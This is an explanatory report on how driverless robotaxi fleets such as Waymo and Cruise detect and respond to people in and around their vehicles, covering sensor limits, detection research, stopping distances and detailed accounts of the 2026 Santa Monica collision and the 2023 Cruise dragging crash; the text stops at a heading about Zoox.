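# How driverless fleets detect and respond to unexpected people in and around their vehicles

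## Driverless fleets and the people their task leaves out

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying riders. In December 2025, a woman at MacArthur Park in Los Angeles ordered one for her daughter from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The two of them found a man trapped in the trunk. He had apparently climbed in after an earlier rider left it open, according to KABC's *Woman finds stranger in Waymo trunk during ride in LA* (2025).

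The task of a driverless fleet is to take riders from one address to another, but its vehicles also encounter people whom that task doesn't cover, such as a man in the trunk, a pedestrian under the car, or a passenger who will not wake. Fleets have to respond with some mix of software, remote staff and crews who drive out to the vehicle. Most public information about these responses concerns Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors used to run.

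### The parts of the service

Waymo uses two electric models with added sensors, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai. The automated driving system (ADS), the onboard hardware and software, does all the driving. Four teams support it around the clock, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California commission that licenses its passenger service, describes their jobs. Rider support staff speak with passengers. Remote assistance staff answer the ADS's requests for information about confusing scenes. The event response team handles crashes and other serious events and deals with first responders. Roadside assistance crews go to the car, and Waymo sometimes hires a towing firm as well.

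An ADS has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive, including location, road type, speed and weather. The domain that California approved for Waymo in November 2025 covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at any speed limit and any hour, in rain and in fog, but excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can narrow those limits at any time, and so can the state. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways after its cars entered construction zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, which its spokesperson described as temporary in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

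Waymo's description of its operational design domain covers roads, weather and hours but not people, so a car with a stranger in its trunk can be well inside that domain.

The other basic term is the minimal risk condition, a low-risk state, usually a stop, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. California's legal definition is narrower, applying when the ADS fails or when a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. Waymo also designs its cars to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. A sleeping rider triggers none of these responses, because the software is working and the car is on a road it may use. The car responds only if a sensor reading that the designers planned for prompts it or a person notices the rider.

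### What a taxi driver does besides driving

In an ordinary taxi, the driver notices unexpected people in and around the car and does several other jobs besides driving. Waymo divides these jobs between equipment and staff.

| What a taxi driver does | What does it in a Waymo |
|---|---|
| Notices a stranger in the car | Cabin cameras and other sensors; rider support staff, who can view the cabin |
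| Wakes a sleeping rider | Rider support, by voice through the speakers; first responders if that fails |
| Looks under the car | Outside sensors and camera feeds, which remote staff can view; after that, whoever reaches the car |
| Helps an injured person | Rider support asks about injuries; ambulance crews give the care |
| Calls for help | Rider support or the event response team; riders can also dial 911, the US emergency number, from the app |

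Remote staff can do most of what a driver does by voice, but little of what a driver does by hand. A driver can shout at a sleeping passenger or shake him, but remote staff can only talk through the speakers and watch through the cabin cameras, as TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes. If nobody answers, company rules often require them to call 911. When riders forget to close a door, operators sometimes pay nearby gig workers to go and shut it.

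Looking under the car is probably the driver's hardest job to replace. A driver can crouch and check in a few seconds, but remote staff see only what the cameras cover, and nobody from the company can look in person until a crew arrives.

Remote staff have some advantages over a driver, though. In January 2025 a man got into a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to drive it away. A technician noticed, immobilised the car and called the police (AZFamily, *How Waymo prevented a man in LA from stealing driverless vehicle*, 2025). Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, told the station that a stranger getting into an Uber or a Lyft would be far more worrying. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, similarly argues that a taxi driver may not know what to do in a medical emergency.

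Both arguments are reasonable when somebody knows there is a problem, but weaker when nobody does. According to *Incident 1337* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Waymo's systems reportedly did not detect the man in the trunk before sending the car to its next customer.

### Four groups of people

The task leaves out four groups of people. Fleets use different sensors to detect each group and different staff to deal with it.

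- **People on the road or under the vehicle.** Pedestrians and cyclists are part of normal driving, and Waymo designs its cars to detect even a crowd that has gathered in the roadway. The hard cases are people who have fallen, who are lying down or hidden close to the bodywork, or whom a collision has left beneath the car.
- **People inside without permission.** The man in the trunk and the would-be thief both belong here. Permission depends on company rules as well as on behaviour. In California a rider under 18 must travel with an adult account holder, while in Nashville Waymo (2026) lets teenagers of 13 to 17 hail a car by themselves if they have a link to a parent. A fifteen-year-old alone on the back seat may be a customer in one city and a violation in the other, and a camera image cannot settle which.
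- **Riders in trouble, or causing it.** These people have every right to be in the car, at least when the trip begins. Some fall asleep or become ill, and at least two have given birth on the way. Others harass a fellow passenger or grab the steering wheel.
- **People acting on the vehicle from outside.** They block its path, vandalise it or tamper with its sensors. Police officers and firefighters belong here too when they need the car out of the way, although the right response to them is to cooperate.

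People can move between groups quickly. For example, someone who climbs onto the hood to stop a car may slide off in front of its wheels, and a request for more space then no longer helps.

### From carrying on to sending a crew

The possible responses, in rough order of how much they interrupt the trip and how many people they involve, are these:

1. **Continue.** The car drives on, perhaps by another route. When one Waymo meets an unplanned road closure, the company can direct the rest of the fleet around it.
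2. **Slow down.** The ADS gives a person room and time. Waymo's cars can also show a symbol on the roof to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding.
3. **Stop.** The car halts where it is or looks for a place to pull over. To choose the place, the ADS combines what the sensors detect, such as an open kerb or other road users, with a detailed map of the road. It also takes account of parking law and the effect on traffic.
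4. **Stay stopped.** The car remains where it is until moving is safe. Waymo prescribes this when someone has interfered with the outside sensors, and the system alerts rider support at the same time.
5. **Ask remote staff.** The ADS sends a request, and a person looks at the camera feeds and replies with information or a suggestion. Waymo aims to answer within seconds.
6. **Speak to the person.** Staff can talk to riders through the cabin speakers and play recorded messages to people outside. One message explains that the car needs more space to move. Another tells a person to stop because the authorities are coming. The car can play some messages without staff.
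7. **Call emergency services.** Rider support calls 911 for an apparent medical emergency. If staff see what may be a crime by a rider, they also end the trip so that the car pulls over.
8. **Send a crew.** Roadside assistance or a towing firm goes to the car. Remote staff can meanwhile order another Waymo for the stranded rider.

In a real event, these steps rarely happen one at a time. When the onboard software detects a possible collision, it immediately notifies the remote teams, who may call an ambulance while the car is stopped and the rider is answering questions.

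Waymo's cars routinely ask remote staff for help. In California, they made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The count covers every kind of difficulty on the road, so it does not show how many stops involved an unexpected person.

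### When stopping is the wrong choice

Stopping is often the cautious response to something strange, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops. Waymo designs its vehicles to avoid stopping on railway tracks, even in slow, heavy traffic. On a freeway, traffic coming from behind could hit a car stopped in a lane. In that situation, Waymo makes a rare exception to its usual practice and lets event response staff move the car remotely onto the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

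A stopped driverless car can block first responders at a fire or a crash. Waymo's cars are supposed to detect such scenes from a distance and turn away, with a multi-point turn if necessary, but they have not always done so. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, told developers that driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances. The problem is worse when many cars stop at once. TTNews reports that after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 Waymos stood in the streets until people moved them, and some were in the way of first responders.

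A stop can also trap a rider among hostile people who have surrounded the car. Waymo's first defence is to keep its vehicles away from places where it expects trouble.

Unlike stopping in place, pulling over requires the car to move first, and even a few metres can be disastrous if someone is underneath. In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach the kerb. California defines the minimal risk condition as low-risk but doesn't specify for whom. The rider, a person under the car and an ambulance driver waiting behind it may each need the car to do something different.

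### How large the fleets are

Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in January 2026 and 500,000 by late March. On 17 November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million", according to the research company FutureSearch, which also found that Alphabet had left the weekly number out of its last two quarterly earnings calls. While the reported trip figure stayed flat, weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, by FutureSearch's account.

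California has the firmest numbers because the state collects them. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, a state record. Waymo was operating in 15 cities nationwide by the end of October, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It had about 4,000 cars that month, and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

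Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas in the summer of 2026 against Waymo's 577, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, and human monitors in Tesla's cars sometimes took the wheel. Amazon's Zoox had just begun to charge for rides in Las Vegas. Chinese companies such as Baidu also run large driverless services, but there is little public evidence on how their cars and staff treat unexpected people.

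The larger a fleet grows, the more often it encounters rare events. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless vehicles, says that a company with more than about a hundred cars can no longer ignore events that were once too unusual to matter. At half a million trips a week, something that happens once in a million trips happens about every two weeks. With 20,000 cars, each making trips at the same rate as now, it would happen two or three times a week.

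In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their California distance without a rider. A customer found the man in the trunk in Los Angeles, but a car driving without a rider has no customer to notice someone the sensors miss. That person goes undiscovered until remote staff, a passer-by or the next rider finds them.

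## Detecting people who are close, hidden or on the ground

An ADS avoids people in four steps. Sensors measure the surroundings, a detector picks out objects and classifies them, a tracker follows each object from one moment to the next, and a prediction model estimates where it will go. An error in one step carries into the next, so if the detector classifies a crouching child as a bag, the model will predict that the child will stay still.

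### What each sensor contributes

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances, by day or night. Fewer points land on an object the farther away it is. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) reports that a high-resolution lidar recorded an average of 135 points on a person 5 to 10 metres away but only 9 at 25 to 30 metres, which is enough to detect an object but gives little information about what it is.

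Cameras capture the colour and texture that distinguish a person from a post of the same height, but they measure distance only indirectly and need light. *CLIFE* (2026), which describes a sensor system for road junctions, reports that cameras missed people in low light and glare, and that sparse lidar points made wheelchair users and cyclists hard to detect.

Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car. It works well in rain and fog but shows shapes only coarsely. A person lying still has no speed to measure, and their echo can be lost among those from the road and parked cars.

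Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Kramer and colleagues measured how much cameras add to lidar, but did not test radar. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. The best lidar-only detector scored 53.4, one that added a colour camera scored 60.5, and their own design, PaintFusion, which also uses a thermal camera, scored 65.4.

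### Recognising someone who is partly hidden

A detector attaches a confidence value to each object it finds, and engineers set the threshold that this value must reach before the car acts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight camera detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7 per cent of them when every detection counted and 44 per cent when the threshold was 0.5. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1 per cent and 8 per cent respectively. With a low threshold, the car detects more people but also brakes for things that aren't there.

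In the same tests, miss rates rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when lower-body joints were hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. This makes people stepping out from between parked cars harder to detect, because the cars hide their legs first. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road. Earlier research that Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite found that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

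These research detectors worked from single photographs. A robotaxi also has lidar and records the same person many times, so its miss rates should be much lower. The pattern may still hold, because a parked car blocks laser pulses as well as a camera's view.

### Recognising someone on the ground

Most public driving datasets contain few people who are lying down. Kramer and colleagues built a dataset for search-and-rescue robots, with 19,700 labelled frames of people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors. They trained each detector twice, once on all the data and once without any people lying down, then tested both versions on the same images.

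| Detector | Sensors | Walking people | Lying people | Lying people, when training included none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.5 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour camera | 62.6 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour and thermal cameras | 68.0 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

Extra sensors raised the overall score but did not improve detection of people on the ground, which depended on whether the detector had trained on examples of them. Without those examples, PaintFusion almost completely failed to detect fallen people, yet its overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4. A developer who watched the overall score could easily overlook the failure.

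Part of the gap between walking and lying people may come from the scoring. A detection counts only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined volume. If the predicted box sits 10 cm too high, a standing person's box still overlaps by almost 90 per cent, but a lying person's box that is 30 cm tall overlaps by only 50 per cent, the minimum that counts. The scoring cannot explain the fall to almost zero, though, because both versions of each detector were scored the same way.

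The experiment doesn't measure how well any robotaxi detects a fallen pedestrian. The test clips came from the same recordings as the training clips, which probably inflates the scores. The sensors were also stationary. Waymo has far more data and can stage or simulate falls, but it has not published how many fallen people its training data contains.

### Following a person and predicting a path

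A tracker links detections over time. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. At ten frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 m/s should be 14 cm further along in each new frame. If the next detection is near the predicted position and about the right size, the tracker treats it as the same person.

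Because single frames contain false alarms, trackers often need several detections before they confirm a new object. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres.

A system that favours objects it is already tracking can make this worse. *CARE* (2026) examines adaptive lidar, which concentrates its measurements where the software predicts they will be needed. In a test on a real vehicle, objects that had just appeared received as few as 1 to 5 measurement cells, compared with 117 to 123 for objects inside areas already covered. *CARE* proposes reserving some of the lidar's capacity for objects that a camera detects but the software isn't yet tracking. The reserve made no difference in this test because the camera had failed.

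A fall also disrupts tracking. Within about a second, a person 1.7 metres tall becomes an object 30 cm tall and 1.7 metres long, and stops moving forward. A tracker that matches objects by size may drop the old track and start a new one, with no history and perhaps the wrong class. The obvious remedy is to carry the old label over to the new track, since an object lying where a pedestrian stood a second ago is almost certainly that pedestrian.

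The simplest way to predict a person's path is to assume that they will keep moving at their current speed. More elaborate models learn from recorded behaviour and estimate several possible paths, including whether someone at the kerb will cross. In one week, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Company representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that the law requires cars to yield regardless of what the software predicts.

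A fall can also invalidate a reasonable prediction of when a person will leave the car's path. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane in 2.5 seconds, so a car waiting at a junction might start to creep forward before the lane is empty. If the person trips, they will still be in the lane as the car moves towards it.

Something like this happened in San Francisco's Noe Valley on 28 August 2026, when Ben Fisher's two-year-old daughter fell in a crosswalk on Sanchez Street. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), Fisher said that a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward and put himself and her stroller between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He noticed its signal for yielding to pedestrians but did not wait to find out whether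 it would stop. He said he thought his child "could have very easily been killed".

Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. If so, the car stopped for a toddler on the ground. On Fisher's account, it may have stopped for a grown man with a stroller, who is much easier to detect. Time-stamped sensor data could show which account is right, but a parent standing in the road can judge only from the car's movement and a symbol on its roof.

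### The blind zones beside and beneath the car

A sensor on the roof can see a long way, but the roof blocks much of its view of the ground next to the car. Suppose a lidar sits 2 metres above the road, in the middle of a roof that is 1.6 metres high and extends 0.8 metres to each side. Its lowest line of sight past the roof edge reaches the road 3.2 metres from the side of the car. A child one metre tall standing within 1.2 metres of the side is completely below that line, and so is a person lying within 2.6 metres whose body rises 30 cm above the ground.

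Robotaxi makers add sensors lower down to cover the area close to the vehicle. Waymo's Jaguars, for example, have lidars and cameras around the body. There is little public evidence on how well such sensors detect people. Kramer and colleagues, for instance, scored only people between 5 and 30 metres away. At very short range a camera may see just a sleeve or the top of a head, and recognising a person from that is a different problem from recognising a whole pedestrian across the street.

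People under the vehicle are even harder to detect. Sensors on the bumpers and sides point outwards, so they might detect a leg that sticks out but not a body lying entirely between the wheels. The ADS then has to rely on earlier tracking data. If a tracked person disappears at the front bumper and does not reappear elsewhere, the software should treat the person as being under the car until there is good evidence otherwise. In the October 2023 crash, Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian. Earlier tracking data cannot help if someone crawls under a parked car while its sensors are off.

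### When detection comes too late

Even perfect detection cannot help until the person comes into view, and after that the car still needs room to stop. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. The car covers vt at full speed during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking.

A car travelling at 11.2 m/s (25 mph) needs about 14.5 metres to stop if its brakes take hold after 0.5 seconds and slow it at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It travels 5.6 metres before the brakes take hold and just under 9 metres afterwards. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, only 4.4 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the child at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

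| Speed | Stopping distance | Result if a child appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.7 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 7.9 m | Stops in time |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | Hits the child at about 4 mph |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | Hits the child at about 18 mph |

Driving at 25 mph instead of 20 adds about 14 mph to the speed of impact. Slowing down before anyone appears therefore helps more than a slightly better detector. At 10 mph, a car could have stopped within the 4 metres that separated the Waymo from Fisher and his daughter.

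*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner that treats the hidden road ahead as clear but always keeps an emergency stop available in case it isn't. The simulated example is a stationary car behind the crest of a hill, but the same logic applies to a child behind a van. With the values used above, a car should go no faster than about 20 mph if someone could appear 10 metres ahead, and about 12 mph if they could appear 5 metres ahead.

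Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this kind of caution to camera-only driving models in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets, so that the pedestrian emerged 1.1 to 2 seconds before a potential collision. An expert program that reacted after 0.5 seconds and braked at up to 8 m/s² supplied the correct behaviour. After each round of training, the team generated more of the cases that the model still failed.

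After the training, the two models handled more of the 200 test scenarios without a predicted collision. ReCogDrive rose from 39 to 76.5 per cent, and AutoVLA from 26.1 to 57.9 per cent. In trials with a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed safely four times out of five, compared with once before the training, though five runs are very few. The models improved mainly because they learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle. Their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved much less.

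Driverless vehicles can also be too cautious. Luo and colleagues paired each scenario with an identical street that had no pedestrian, to teach the models when not to brake. Without those pairs, the collision-free share rose to 94.4 per cent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. On real roads, braking like this puts the traffic behind at risk. Maxwell mentions an empty Waymo that suddenly stopped in the middle of a Denver street in August 2026, setting off a crash among three human-driven vehicles. Police found the Waymo not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

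### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight.

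The child fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the street. The NTSB reports minor injuries that did not require an ambulance, but local police, quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), said first responders had examined her and reported no injuries. This was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

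Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The difference is plausible. If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², the computer needs to brake only about 0.3 seconds earlier than the person to hit her at 6 mph instead of 14. But outsiders cannot reproduce the figure, because Waymo's post omits the distance at which she appeared and the inputs to the model.

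A bigger problem is that the comparison starts too late. The post does not name the model, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which builds on Waymo's (2022) response-time framework. NIEON mainly estimates when an attentive person would react to a threat. It does not assess whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a line of cars dropping off children. If the ADS took 0.2 seconds to brake, the girl would have appeared about 5 metres away. A person driving at 12 mph could have stopped in time, even with a slower reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

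In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model better suited to that question, called ReD, or Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026). It also simulates how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into conflicts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind it. All seven researchers work at Waymo or Delft University of Technology, but the research code is available to other academics, who could test it on cases like this one.

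Whether the car had been speeding is also in dispute. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. At 17 mph, it would have left the slower zone about two seconds before the impact. However, it had just turned left from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the preliminary report does not give its speed in the slower zone.

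The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened a separate investigation five days after the crash. According to the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its vehicles detect and classify children, individually and in groups, but the space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

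## After contact with a person: staying stopped or moving

The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman and, less than two seconds later, moved towards the kerb without human direction while she was underneath the car.

A vehicle's post-contact response is what it does in the seconds and minutes after it touches a person or object. The main choice is whether to stay put or clear the lane. The Cruise crash is the best-documented case of a vehicle choosing wrongly.

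### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why the car moved. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recordings frame by frame and interviewed Cruise staff. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, together with a law firm's report on the company's conduct. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two documents and read additional speeds off Exponent's graphs.

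At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing from right to left against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

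The times below count from the moment the Cruise car's bumper touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
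| −0.25 | ADS sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph at most |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the movement | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a fault state | Moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

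Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The ADS had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and it classified both her and the Nissan correctly. At 4.8 seconds before contact, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not what would happen if they hit each other.

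About a second after the Nissan struck the woman, the ADS began to track her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the driverless car hit her. The ADS braked because something it had not identified was occupying the road ahead, but this slowed the car by only half a mile per hour before impact.

### How one wrong estimate set the car moving

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to NHTSA a month after the crash, a program called the Collision Detection Subsystem determined how the car responded to an impact. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay there, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed.

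The program classified what the car had hit well enough. It separated vehicles and other large objects from everything else, which it treated as a person. So although the ADS no longer recognised the woman, it responded as if it had hit somebody.

The program wrongly recorded a side impact. It located the impact using the latest tracking data for nearby objects, but the woman was so low and so close to the front of the car that the lidars supplying those data could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The program therefore placed her beside the car.

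A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the side impact led to what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking. Treating the two differently makes some sense, since a person who bumps into a door usually ends up next to the car, while a person hit by the bumper may go under it. But the rule inferred the person's current position from the point of impact, which came from the tracker that had just lost her. Someone low and close to the bumper is both hard to track and likely to end up underneath, so the estimate was least reliable when an error would do the most harm.

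The car was already in the outermost lane, with a bike lane to its right, so it should have stayed there even under the wrong rule. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the ADS calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. It waited 0.05 seconds and moved off, although there was no rider on board who could benefit. The car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been right.

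The car's data contained several signs that someone was underneath. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel went over her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the ADS briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer inferred from the recorded data that the car had probably moved with her beneath it, and noted that the video had shifted vertically.

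A fault monitor finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel, where her legs were, had turned by a different amount from the other wheels, and the system treated this as a malfunction. Exponent describes the stop as immediate. Koopman disputes this because Cruise defined that fault state as one in which the car slows gradually. The timing supports him, since a car at 7.7 mph needs about half a second to stop under hard braking and this one took three seconds. Without the fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), the distance over which Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a safe place to pull over.

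Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise said the causes Exponent identified matched its internal analysis.

### Koopman's lessons

Koopman thinks the car made mistakes well before the pullover. He also warns that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

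He objects that the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He says this conflicts with a California law on how drivers should approach pedestrians in crosswalks. The law is looser than he suggests, because it requires drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, and the car's prediction was correct. Still, if the car had held 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would have been about 4.6 metres further back and 8 mph slower just before she stopped in front of the Nissan.

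Koopman also argues that the car could have avoided hitting her even after she landed in its lane. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just in time. She landed at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needed 4.8 of the available 6.55 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold. If the software had taken another 0.2 seconds to react, the car would still have hit her, but at about 10 mph instead of 18.6 mph. The ADS took more than half a second, which is slow for a system whose makers advertise fast reactions.

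His best point about the first impact concerns the collision in the next lane, where the Nissan hit the woman 2.1 seconds before the Cruise car's last chance to brake in time. A simple instruction to brake when another vehicle hits a person nearby would have been enough. The software would not have needed to predict where she would land or foresee the rest of the sequence, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" and which nobody could reasonably expect it to predict in full. Such collisions are so rare that the instruction would seldom cause a needless stop.

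Exponent agrees that the lack of anticipation contributed to the crash, but doubts that a person would have done better. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed more than a second to stop. That may excuse the first impact, but it is irrelevant to the dragging, where Exponent's comparison found that a human driver would have done better than the car.

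Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car should not move until the position of every pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. It should also wait briefly for remote assistance, even if that annoys the drivers behind. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had already been moving for some of that time. According to notes of a later interview, one of them saw the woman on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". If the car had waited ten seconds, they would have had a chance to intervene before it moved.

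Waiting helps only if the remote staff watching interpret the pictures correctly. Cruise's incident team at first rated the crash as minor, apparently based on information from the remote staff. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard for a car whose sensors cannot see the ground beneath it. Taken literally, it requires the car to stay put after hitting a person until somebody looks underneath. That is reasonable on a 25 mph street, but Koopman does not work out the consequences of staying stopped on a freeway.

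### What Cruise changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told officials plainly about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere.

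The recall that followed covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower. Even the lower rate would be a serious problem for a large fleet. Waymo's cars now drive 6 million miles a week, and at that mileage the same fault would cause a collision about every two weeks at the higher rate and every four months at the lower.

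Cruise told NHTSA that with its new software the car would have stayed still on 2 October. It described the remedy only as an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise improved the software's estimate of where an impact occurred or stopped using that estimate to decide whether the car could move. Either change would prevent a repeat of this crash, but the second would also protect people who collide with the side of a car and fall next to it.

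There was little chance to see how well the update worked. Cruise had installed it in its supervised test cars by the time of the recall, but had ceased operations by January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists both the recall and the end of Cruise's operations as reasons for closing the case.

### Zoox: driving off beside a fallen rider

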